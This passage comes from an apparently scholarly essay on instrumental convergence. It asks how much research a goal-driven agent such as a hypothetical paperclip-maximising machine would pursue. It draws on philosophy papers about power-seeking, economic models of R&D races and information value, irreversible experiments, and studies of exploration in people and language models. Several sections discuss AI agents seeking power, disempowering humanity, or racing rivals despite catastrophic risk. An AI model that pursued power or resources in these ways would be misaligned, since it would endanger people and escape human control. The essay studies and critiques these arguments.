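Because research usually comes before a choice, this bias should matter more for knowledge than the preference for certainty. To check this, we can apply Gallow's assumptions to a free test, with scores that follow a bell curve. Suppose Sia has two methods to choose from, and the test would reveal which of several equally likely conditions the world is in. Sia prefers to run the test about 58% of the time when there are two possible conditions, and about 85% of the time when there are ten. Without the test, Sia has to use one method in all ten conditions, so the good and bad results average out.

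Sia sometimes refuses the free test because Gallow lets it care about the test itself. Gallow defends this with the example of an agent that wants to calculate pi and might dislike any interruption. But the assumption that scores are independent goes much further, allowing a machine to value 1,000 clips highly if it made them without a test and hardly at all if it ran one first. Such a machine isn't treating the test purely as a means. In an online discussion of a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow defended this way of assigning probabilities to desires as the most natural one and asked objectors to suggest another.

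### What free information is worth to a random goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses a different model to answer Gallow and an earlier paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. The random goals in Tarsney's model rank only final outcomes, so the agent doesn't care about the steps that lead to them. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

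Free information can never narrow that range, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney proves that when an option strictly widens the range, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. This result bears most directly on knowledge and is closely related to Good's theorem.

In the choice between methods A and B, a random goal might rank A's yield of 100 clips and B's possible yields of 120 and 70 in any order. If it ranks 100 highest, the agent uses A whatever the test shows, and if it ranks 100 lowest, the agent uses B. The test can change the decision only if 100 ranks between the other two. So even a perfect, free test has value for only one random goal in three.

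General knowledge is useful for many more goals. If a discovery bears on ten separate choices like this one, and the agent's preferences in each are unrelated, it is useless for only (2/3)¹⁰ of random goals, or less than 2%. So the claim that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to learn is much more likely to hold for mathematics or basic physics than for the properties of one alloy.

Tarsney doesn't estimate how much a random agent would give up for information that isn't free. If an option widens the range of possibilities in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept some risk to get it, but how much depends on its goal.

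Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can either rule out one, leaving the others equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other nine equally is sure of a good result if it rules out the bad one, but gets a good result only 11 times out of 12 if it makes a good one more likely. If an agent likes only one outcome, ruling out another gives it a one in nine chance of getting its favourite, and making its favourite more likely raises that chance to one in four.

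An agent that is easy to please has reason to study rare disasters, while one that is hard to please has reason to look for rare successes. There may be no single research programme that suits almost any goal, even if almost any goal justifies some research.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Such power would take a vast amount of knowledge, because the agent would have to know how to produce each outcome. But an agent with one goal needs only the knowledge that helps with that goal. If it is already sure of its 32 paperclips, it gains almost nothing from being able to make anything else.

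### From useful knowledge to massive research

Other critics question the step from what would help an agent to what it will do. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and finds that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence. This objection is weaker for knowledge than for power, because the value of information is already a definite measure of how much knowledge helps with a goal. But the objection regains its force if the agent's goal gives it no way to compare expected results.

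Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument has a consequence for research, because results that arrive after an agent has changed its goal don't help achieve the old one. If the paperclip machine has a 1% chance each year of dropping its goal of making paperclips, it should discount future discoveries about wire by roughly another 1% a year.

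Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and, most strongly, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

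Thorstad writes about power, but the same steps separate weak and strong claims about research. Knowledge might help an agent, and the agent might seek some of it, without turning galaxies into laboratories. An agent with several goals may stop researching much earlier than an agent with one, because research that serves one goal can use up resources the other goals need.

One of Thorstad's objections to Turner and colleagues applies to any argument that counts options. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that all these states are much alike. Counting the facts still to be discovered can mislead us in the same way. For example, an agent could learn the exact weight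 of every grain of sand on a beach without making any better decisions.

Thorstad also argues that we learn little about a real agent from what most rearrangements of its values would favour. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her is not just lucky to have avoided the opposite preference. Training and design make some goals far more likely than others, and Tarsney does not claim that actual AI agents will have nearly random goals. Goals that call for little research may therefore be much more or less common among the agents people build than among all possible goals. If designers mostly gave their agents errands with deadlines, most agents would have little reason to do long research, even if most possible goals called for it.

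## How do rivals and dangerous experiments change the demand for knowledge?

Most of the agents discussed so far deal only with the physical world, and the yield of method B is the same whoever studies it. An agent with rivals also needs strategic knowledge, meaning knowledge of what others can do, want and know. A singleton has no rivals to study and lacks the motives for research that arms races create.

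Strategic knowledge goes out of date much faster than knowledge of physics. If a rival has a 50% chance of changing its plans each year, a finding about those plans stays useful for about two years on average, however patient the agent is. The agent has to keep updating this knowledge for as long as the rival exists.

### Racing for the same discovery

Rivals can also make an agent do more research on ordinary subjects. *Market structure and innovation* (Loury, 1979) models firms that compete for an innovation whose whole reward goes to whoever finds it first. A firm's chance of having won by a given date is its share of the total research effort, multiplied by the chance that anyone has succeeded by then. If one of two equally matched firms doubles its effort, its chance of eventually winning rises from a half to two-thirds, and its rival's falls to a third.

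Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, a reply to Loury under the same title, assumed that firms pay for research continuously until somebody wins. Leaving out set-up costs, a firm's expected profit is then

(Vh − x)/(a + h + r)

Here *V* is the prize, *x* is what the firm spends each year, *h* is the yearly success rate that results, *a* is its rivals' combined success rate and *r* is the discount rate. The numerator is the firm's expected yearly gain while the race lasts. The denominator discounts that gain for impatience and for the chance that somebody ends the race.

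Suppose the prize is worth a million clips and the discount rate is 5%. A success rate of 10% a year uses 20,000 clips a year, and doubling the success rate quadruples that amount. The table compares one owner of two laboratories with two rivals who have one each.

| | One owner | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly success rate of each laboratory | 9% | 18% |
| Clips each laboratory uses per year | 16,000 | 65,000 |
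| Average wait for the discovery | 5.6 years | 2.8 years |
| Present value of all research spending | 140,000 | 316,000 |
| Present value of the prize minus spending | 642,000 | 562,000 |

The rivals spend more than twice as much on research as a single owner of both laboratories, and together end up with 12% less. For the single owner, speeding up one laboratory partly just brings forward a discovery the other would have made, whereas a rival who does so also improves its own chance of taking the prize.

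Adding rivals can raise or lower what each one spends. In this example, ten rivals would each use about 112,000 clips a year. Lee and Wilde found that each firm's spending rises with the number of rivals, whereas Loury had found that it falls. In Loury's model, each firm commits its whole budget at the start, so every new rival makes that budget less likely to win. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay as they go, so a new rival also shortens the time they have to pay. In both models, each firm spends more than would be best for all the firms together.

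Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) found that when results arrive some time after the work, rivals alternate between investing at a declining rate and not investing at all.

### Information that only moves wealth around

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) shows that people can have good reason to pay for information that, unlike the discovery in a race, has no value to the world. In its main example, everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year, each person will receive 200 units if conditions are good, which has a probability of 60%, or 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims to corn that depend on next year's conditions, but nobody can store corn or grow more.

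Suppose one trader secretly learns that next year will be good. Her claim to 80 units of corn in a bad year is now worthless, but she can still sell it at the old price and buy another 133 units for the good year. If she learns that the year will be bad, she can make the opposite trade and have 200 units instead of 80. Before she knows what the news will be, the prospect of learning it is worth as much to her as nearly doubling next year's corn.

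If everyone hears the same news, prices change at once and everyone ends up with the corn they would have had anyway, so the information is worth nothing to the community. A trader who keeps the news secret gains only what others lose.

Forecasts have some value for everyone when people can still decide what to produce. But Hirshleifer calculates that the private gain from being the only one to know can be far larger than the gain from better production, so agents may spend too much on finding things out. In one of his examples, a horse race costs $100 to hold, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. Several owners may still be willing to share the expense because each is convinced that his own horse will win.

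The effect can also partly correct a shortage of research. An inventor who can't stop others from copying the invention may still profit by betting on its consequences. Hirshleifer suggests that Eli Whitney, who spent years trying to defend his patent on the cotton gin, could have speculated in cotton or cotton-growing land. Whether such profits lead to too much research or too little depends on the case.

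A forecast can be worth as much to a paperclip machine as everything it would let the machine take from its rivals. Two such machines could devote enormous resources to predicting each other without increasing the total number of paperclips they make.

### Leaks and insecurity

Rivalry reduces research when others can use the results without doing the research themselves. Suppose two machines each process 10 units a year at a discount rate of 1%. The perfect test of method B is worth 6,000 clips to each of them and uses up 3,000. If the result will leak, each would gain by waiting up to 69 years for the other to run the test. If the test used up 9,000 clips, neither would run it alone, though it would be worth 12,000 to the two together.

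Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar (2008) studied firms in this position, each with some private evidence about which projects are promising. When firms can copy a success and all follow the same strategy, they always delay their experiments, and the loss to society can be arbitrarily large. A leaked discovery does even more harm if the machines are competing for the same galaxies, because it may help the rival take what the discoverer wanted.

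Rivals can also shorten the horizon by adding a risk of destruction. *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) introduced economists' standard method for handling an uncertain lifespan, which weights the value of each future year by the chance of being alive to enjoy it. With a discount rate *r* and a constant yearly chance *d* of destruction, the effective horizon is about 1/(*r* + *d*).

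Rivals affect patient agents most. If the expansion of space is a machine's only other source of loss, a rival with a 0.1% chance of destroying the machine each year cuts its effective horizon from five billion years to a thousand. If *t* years of research bring the yield to 100 − 100/(*t* + 1), the machine should then stop researching after 31 years instead of 71,000. A machine that already discounts the future by 5% a year would hardly change its plans.

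The extra discount applies only if whatever displaces the machine has a different goal. If its successor also aims to make paperclips and inherits its notes, the machine has as much reason to do long research as it would if it faced no risk of displacement.

### When knowledge is a handicap

Good's theorem about free information can fail when others react to what an agent knows. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) points out that in a game where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first player's move hurts the second player.

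Suppose two mining companies sell the same ore, and the price per tonne is 12 minus the number of tonnes they bring to market together. If neither can see the other's choice, each brings 4 tonnes and earns 16. If the second company always finds out what the first has brought before it decides, the first can bring 6 tonnes, knowing that the second's best response is to bring 3. The first then earns 18 and the second earns 9. The second company earns less because the first knows that it will look. If the second could look in secret, it would still earn 16.

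*On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) describes a game in which a player who knows everything about an investment does worse than one who knows very little. Two players each decide whether to invest in a project, and one who invests alone loses 1. The table gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's, where θ is the project's return.

| | Player 2 invests | Player 2 stays out |
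|---|---|---|
| Player 1 invests | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| Player 1 stays out | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

The return is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2. Player 1 knows which it is. Player 2 gets only a signal, which is bad if the return is −1, good if it is 2, and random if it is 0.75.

Player 2 does best to follow the signal, and player 1 does best to invest unless the return is −1. They do equally well when the return is −1 or 2. When it is 0.75, player 1 always invests but player 2 invests only half the time, so player 1 sometimes invests alone and takes a loss. On average, player 1 gets 0.75 and player 2 gets about 0.79.

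Awaya and Krishna compare the two players, but we can also use this example to check whether player 1 would prefer to know less. If player 1 saw player 2's signal instead of the return, both would invest after a good signal and stay out after a bad one, and player 1 would also average 0.79. Seeing the return as well as the signal would not raise that average. Player 1 therefore benefits more here from a rough idea of what player 2 believes than from perfect knowledge of the project.

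Whether information harms its holder depends on the game. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples where it helps everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. Under certain conditions, information can't harm its holder in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. So an agent in an all-out conflict has the least reason to avoid knowledge. An agent that hopes to bargain or cooperate may sometimes do better if others can see that it has stayed uninformed.

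### Irreversible experiments

Even an agent without rivals can destroy itself by exploring. Many results about learning assume the agent can recover from every mistake and eventually return to any earlier situation. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens without that assumption.

Cohen and colleagues considered asymptotically optimal agents, meaning that in any world a computer could simulate, the agent's expected discounted reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its present position. They also assumed that the agent is not in "heaven", where some course of action would bring it almost the maximum possible reward forever. They proved that any event must then either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1. So the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy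 itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself.

For the proof, suppose the agent has tried some course of action a hundred times and then given it up for good. Its experience so far doesn't rule out a world where the 101st attempt would have brought maximum reward forever. An agent that must eventually do well in every possible world can't ignore that one, so it has to try again. By the same argument, it has to try everything infinitely often.

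If a course of action has at least a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving is at most 37% over a million attempts and about 1 in 22,000 over ten million. Falling into a trap doesn't violate the guarantee, because the agent only has to do as well as it can from where it is, which may be easy once it is trapped.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an agent that is certain to find the best policy eventually, but a much smaller one for an agent that maximises its expected reward, which needn't take every possibility seriously forever. Cohen and colleagues point out that AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world and weights each by its probability, may stop exploring.

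They illustrate this with two buttons. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second button is worth trying at the start. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward has fallen to about 1 in 103, and the agent should never press it again. Such an agent might miss a large reward, but it also doesn't need to run dangerous experiments, such as jumping off a cliff to make sure that it can't fly.

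### Black balls

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. Bostrom hypothesizes that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless the world greatly improves its policing and global governance. He regards the question as open, but thinks it would be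 unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

Most of the dangers Bostrom describes require many actors. These may be a few people who want to cause destruction, states with reason to strike first, or millions of people who each do a little harm. A secure singleton could learn how to make the glass-and-battery bomb and choose not to build one.

Even a singleton would face the remaining danger, which is that a technology may carry a hidden risk that causes a disaster even when everyone is careful and cooperative. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. But nuclear scientists also calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb of 1954 would release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because a form of lithium that they had assumed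 was inert added to the explosion. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that they got this calculation wrong rather than the one about the atmosphere.

### Safer ways to learn

If a machine had no safer way to learn how good method B is, it should run the perfect test at up to a 5.7% risk of destroying everything it has. This limit equals the largest share of its resources that the test is worth, and larger stakes change neither figure.

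The more an agent has to lose, the more resources it should be willing to use on a safer method. Suppose a trial has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everything, and a simulation that uses up 1,000 units of resource would remove 90% of that risk. A machine with a million units should skip the simulation, but one with more than about 1.1 billion units should run it first. Larger stakes therefore push an agent towards theory, simulation and small-scale tests. Cohen and colleagues list several safer methods from research on safe exploration, including taking only actions that the agent can probably reverse and asking a mentor for help. They also designed an agent that leaves all its exploring to a mentor and in the long run does at least as well as the mentor would, though the first machine to attempt a dangerous experiment might have no mentor to ask.

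Theory can't remove all the danger, because the theory may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but one analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the true risk in those cases is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. The machine would gain more by having the analysis checked independently than by calculating the risk more precisely.

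Large stakes also make local accidents matter less. A machine with a single planet could lose everything in an experiment that might destroy the planet, but a machine with a billion galaxies could run the same experiment somewhere remote and lose very little. Distance doesn't help if the effects would keep spreading, as they would if an experiment made empty space unstable. A machine should therefore become more careful about such experiments as it expands, even as it becomes bolder about accidents it can contain.

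### More research or different research

A threat that no research can reduce lowers the value of all long studies, so the agent should do fewer of them. If research can reduce the threat, the agent should change what it studies, and may end up doing more research in total.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 clips a year, doesn't discount the future and has a 2% chance of being destroyed each year. It can expect to make 50,000 more clips. The perfect test of method B would add 3,000 to that, while a study that halved the danger would add 50,000, so the machine should be willing to give up nearly 17 times as many clips for the study as for the test. With a 20% discount rate, the same machine would value the test more, at about 270 clips compared with about 220 for halving the danger.

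Competition can also distort the choice of methods. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, analysed two firms racing for a breakthrough, each of which can use a traditional method or a new one that may not work. The firms choose what is best for the two together only if they are equally good at exploiting the new method.

Rivalry and danger conflict most when checking whether an experiment is safe takes time. Bostrom imagines that careful calculations had given a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years. A secure machine should wait, since the delay would lose it only about two billionths of its future. If a rival would take everything by finishing first, the machine should wait only if the rival has less than a 1% chance of finishing within the ten years. The leaders of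 the Manhattan Project feared a German bomb, and Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead. Waiting might not have saved them anyway, because a rival's explosion would have carried the same risk of igniting the atmosphere.

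## Do people, firms and AI systems learn more when more is at stake?

An ideal agent learns more when it has longer to use what it learns, or when it controls more. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have tested whether real agents do the same, over horizons of a few seconds to a few decades.

### One choice left, or six

In 2014, the psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon Task, a game with two slot machines. The machines give different numbers of points on average, and the points from each machine vary around its average with a standard deviation of 8. The experimenters dictate the first four plays. The player then has either one free choice or six.

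As in other bandit problems, trying a machine to learn about it makes sense only if the player has more choices left. Wilson and colleagues therefore compared players' first free choices in short and long games.

The dictated plays separate two kinds of exploration. In some games, the player sees one machine once and the other three times. If she picks the less familiar machine more often with six choices left than with one, she is seeking information, which psychologists call directed exploration. Someone who merely enjoys uncertainty would pick it equally often in both cases. In other games, she sees each machine twice, so she would learn equally from either. If she picks the machine with the lower average more often when the horizon is longer, her choices have only become more variable, which psychologists call random exploration.

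We can estimate the value of information here. Suppose a player starts with no idea of the machines' averages and has to settle on one machine after her first free choice. With six choices left, she should try the less familiar machine even if its average so far is almost 4 points lower.

Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, gave the task to 82 students.

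| First free choice | One choice left | Six choices left |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the less familiar machine | 51.5% | 54.9% |
| Picks the machine with the lower average | 28.8% | 35.5% |

The increase in random exploration was clear, but the increase in directed exploration was small enough that it could have been due to chance. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found clear increases in both, using a much larger sample of 1,392 people pooled from earlier experiments.

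They also tested whether the extra variability was random, since a flexible enough neural network should find any hidden pattern. Their networks predicted about 81% of first choices in short games but only 73% in long ones. Giving the networks each player's identity narrowed the gap to about six points, and the gap was present even in people's first game. A better model might still find a pattern, but the simplest explanation is that people choose more randomly when they have longer to benefit.

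An ideal player would never choose at random, except to break a tie. Random choice is a crude way to explore, but it takes almost no calculation. The horizon doesn't seem to be the only cause of random choice. In the long game, choices became more predictable as players neared the last of their six. Yet even the last choice, when players had no further use for information, was less predictable than the only choice in a short game, perhaps because people take less care over a choice when it is one of six.

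The students also answered 27 questions about money, such as whether they would prefer $11 today or $30 in a week. Those who discounted delayed money more steeply did less directed exploration, as the theory predicts, with a correlation of −0.30. However, the difference came from short games, where impatient students picked the unfamiliar machine more often even though the information was useless. In long games, where information was useful and the theory predicts they would seek less of it, they picked that machine about as often as everyone else. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suspect that impatient people also like risk.

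Impatience about money should hardly matter in this game, because at the students' average discount rate, waiting a minute reduces a reward's value by about 0.002%. The Horizon Task therefore gives good evidence that people respond to the number of choices left, but almost none about how patience affects research. With only two horizons, it also can't show whether exploration grows in proportion to the horizon, to its square root or to its logarithm.

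### Cancers that take longer to study

Drug companies plan over much longer periods. To win US approval for a cancer drug, a company usually has to show that patients live longer on the drug, which takes more time if they would have lived for years without it. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials. A privately sponsored trial of a treatment for advanced cancer took three years, while a publicly funded trial of a treatment for early cancer took 18 years.

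The same pattern appears in nearly four decades of cancer trials, with fewer trials for patients who tend to live longer. About 10% of patients whose cancer has spread to distant organs survive for five years, and nearly 12,000 trials enrolled such patients. About 70% of patients whose cancer has not spread survive that long, and about 6,000 trials enrolled them. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

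Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers have fewer trials because they offer fewer promising treatments. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, where regulators often accept blood cell counts as evidence, so companies needn't wait to see how long patients live. For these cancers, higher survival was not associated with fewer trials. This is strong evidence that the wait itself discourages research, although blood cancers may differ from others in ways that the data don't capture.

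A patient funder would also prefer quick results, other things being equal, but private research declined more than public research as survival rose. With each ten-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by about 8.6%, and the number of privately funded trials fell by roughly another 4.4%. Among trials with a known sponsor, essentially all those lasting over 20 years were publicly funded.

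Companies may be too impatient, or patents may give them too short a horizon. An American patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually file for one before trials begin. Suppose two drugs would earn the same yearly profit, and the discount rate is 5%. If a company files at the start of each trial, a drug with a three-year trial has 17 years of protection left, and one with an 18-year trial has two. The quick drug's protected profits are then worth about 13 times as much at the outset. If patients go on benefiting from each drug forever, the quick one is worth only about twice as much to them. (American law can add up to five years to a patent to make up for time in trials, which would reduce the 13 to about four.)

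Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect comes from impatience and how much from patents, and only impatience matters for an agent that needs no patent. They estimate that American patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays, but this assumes that other cancers would have responded to shorter trials much as blood cancers did.

### Does research grow in proportion to size?

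*Who Does R&D and Who Patents?* (1982) examined how much about 2,600 American manufacturers spent on research and development (R&D) in 1976. A firm with 1% more sales spent about 1% more on R&D, although very small and very large firms spent slightly more than this pattern predicts.

Cohen and Klepper (1996) reviewed many such findings in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*. Within an industry, larger firms are more likely to do research and do more of it, but get fewer innovations per dollar. Cohen and Klepper argue that size is still an advantage in research, because a large firm can spread the cost of a discovery over more output, much as in the economist Wilson's 1975 theory of scale. Many economists had inferred from the findings that size brings no such advantage.

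Suppose a research project would cost $1 million and save one cent on every unit sold. It is worth doing for a firm that sells 500 million units but not for one that sells 50 million. The larger firm therefore accepts less promising projects and gets less from its average research dollar, even if it wastes nothing.

An agent that starts with 10¹² units of resource and becomes 100 times as large should do about 1.2 times as much research if its returns follow the exponential curve, 10 times as much on the 1/*k* curve, 85 times as much on the logarithmic curve and 100 times as much on the power curve. If each firm were an agent studying one problem, the proportional pattern in the data would fit the last two curves far better than the first two. It would fit a research share that is fixed or declines very slowly better than research that grows only as the square root or logarithm of size.

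But large firms usually study more problems. In *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation*, Clancy points out that larger firms often have more product lines. A firm with 100 equal product lines should do 100 times as much research as a firm with one, even if the square-root rule holds exactly within each line. The proportional pattern would then reflect how many questions firms face, rather than how fast the returns to studying any one question fall.

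Data on separate business units partly avoid this problem. In 1987, Cohen, Levin and Mowery found that among units that did research, the share of sales spent on it did not vary with size. Larger units were more likely to do some research, as we would expect if projects have a minimum useful size. A unit's industry explained nearly half of the variation in the share spent on research. This suggests that the available discoveries, and how easily a firm can profit from them, matter much more than size.

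Even within one business unit, research budgets might be proportional to size for other reasons. Managers may set research at a customary percentage of sales. Lenders may be reluctant to fund research, so firms have to pay for it out of profits. Successful research also makes firms grow, so size may be partly a result of research rather than the reason for it.

### When the number of patients changes

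Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided that last problem by using changes in market size that no drug company could have caused. As the large generation born after the Second World War aged, the American market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use. The number of new drugs for each age group changed in the same direction as its market.

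Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% increase in the potential market for a type of drug led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs of that type. They calculated the potential market only from the ages and incomes of the population. Other data suggested that a 1% increase in this measure went with about a 4% increase in actual sales, so innovation probably grew roughly in proportion to sales. They add that the extra drugs might be less useful than the others, in which case the value of innovation would grow more slowly than the number of drugs.

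Their model also gives a reason not to apply this result to a singleton. In the model, the firm with the best drug does no research, because a better one would only take sales from the drug it already sells. All the research comes from outsiders who hope to displace that firm, and they keep entering until nobody can expect a profit. A singleton would own the whole market, so there would be no outsiders doing research to displace it.

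The cancer data, by contrast, suggest that research grows more slowly than the square root of the stakes. After allowing for survival, Budish and colleagues found that a cancer with twice as many patients had only about 18% more trials. At that rate, 100 times as many patients would mean about three times as many trials, whereas a square-root relationship would give ten. But if trials for common cancers also enroll more people, total research would grow faster than the number of trials. The number of patients is also only a rough measure of what a treatment is worth. Together, the two studies leave the relationship between stakes and research quite uncertain, even within medicine.

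### Do large firms learn too much?

Firms also spend money on forecasts. *The Macroeconomics of Data* (Asriyan and Kohlhas, 2025) compares American managers' predictions of their own firms' revenue with actual revenue. Between 2002 and 2022, accuracy one year ahead improved by 24–41%, depending on the measure, and larger firms made better forecasts.

Managers of large firms also did better in a separate survey about the wider economy, which no single firm controls. This supports the theory that large operations buy better information over the alternative that their revenue is simply steadier.

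Asriyan and Kohlhas then built a model in which a firm uses information to decide how much to produce, what to produce and what to charge each customer. Using information for production decisions can make the economy more productive, but using it to set prices can help the firm take more from its customers and may lead it to distort what it sells them. Firms, especially large ones, may therefore have reason to gather more data than is good for society as a whole, like the trader in Hirshleifer's example who profits from secret news about the harvest.

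They estimate that without the improvements in data processing, American productivity would have been 5.3–6.7% lower in 2022, but people's welfare only 0.1–2.1% lower. The welfare range is wide because firm-level data can reveal little about price discrimination. Under some conditions in the model, firms gather too little data. When they gather too much, it is too much only from society's point of view. A machine that controlled all production and had no customers would have no use for this kind of information.

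### Language models with more attempts

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also act as agents that take many steps towards a goal. In 2023, the psychologists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave the Horizon Task to GPT-3, an early model, and found no sign of directed exploration. Models are much better now, but an agent's score on a task still doesn't always show whether it explored badly or made poor use of what it found.

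*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates what an agent loses by exploring too little from what it loses by failing to use what it knows. Suppose the best possible score is 100, an agent's discoveries would have allowed 70, and it scored 60. It lost 30 points in the first way and 10 in the second. Almost all the models tested, which date from 2024, explored no better than random moves would. The exceptions were Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

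Later agents have also misjudged when to stop. In *UltraHorizon* (2025), agents had to explore unfamiliar settings such as an imaginary genetics laboratory. With no limit on steps, some submitted their answers too early and others too late. Stopping early brought no benefit in the task, so it looks like a failure to explore. It might also be a habit from training, if developers had rewarded the models for finishing quickly.

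An unskilled agent can gain little from further research even when there is plenty left to find. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained agents to research difficult questions with search tools and found that a large step budget brought little benefit early in training. Agents that had lost the right line of enquiry filled the extra steps with useless actions. Training worked better when the horizon started short and grew as the agent improved.

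*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a longer horizon in training produces more exploration. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. This method ordinarily scores each attempt at a task separately, so an agent gets no credit for learning something from a failed attempt. The researchers instead treated up to three attempts as one game and rewarded early actions partly for later success. After each failure, the agent wrote a note about what had gone wrong and read it before trying again.

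The table compares the paper's method with the best ordinary method, both using the same small model, Qwen3-4B. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, MineSweeper is a search for safe squares among hidden mines, and Webshop is a simulated online store.

| Success rate | Ordinary training, 1 attempt | Ordinary training, 3 attempts | Training across attempts, 1 attempt | Training across attempts, 3 attempts |
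|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the agents trained across attempts did worse than the ordinary agents at first but much better by the third attempt, as we would expect if they gave up some immediate success to learn. Their attempts were also more varied. Variety alone isn't enough to succeed, because the untrained model's attempts varied most and usually failed.

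These figures help distinguish a failure to explore from a correct judgement that exploring isn't worthwhile. If only the first attempt at MineSweeper counts, the ordinary agent does better and has no reason to explore more. If each later attempt counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the exploring agent does better once that fraction exceeds about 0.36 in MineSweeper, or about 0.33 in Webshop.

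A higher discount factor in training did not always help. A factor of 0.6 between attempts worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 worked best in MineSweeper, where the agent has to uncover hidden information. In Sokoban, agents that kept only their written notes succeeded 56.4% of the time within three attempts, compared with 34.8% for agents that kept only a record of their past moves.

Training can therefore make a language model explore more. But the agents always trained with up to three attempts, so we can't tell whether they would explore less if they knew they had only one, as people do in the Horizon Task. The experiment also varied the number of attempts, not the size of the reward, so it isn't evidence about larger stakes.

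### How patient are language models?

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave several models the 27 money questions that the students had answered. The standard method fits a curve on which a reward of *A* after *D* days is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) now, so a higher *k* means less patience. The last column converts each *k* into the present value of $100 due in 186 days, the longest delay in the questionnaire.

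| Who answered | *k* per day | Value now of $100 in 186 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $68 |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | $29 |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | $18 |

The models seem more patient than people, but they still value a reward almost a quarter less if it is delayed by six months. That makes them far less patient than the machines that would study for a million years before expanding.

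The numbers are also less reliable than they look. Three models got exactly the same *k*, probably because 27 questions can distinguish only a limited number of rates. When the researchers asked the Qwen models to answer as a heroin user, *k* rose by a factor of about 1.6, so the rate depends partly on the role the model plays.

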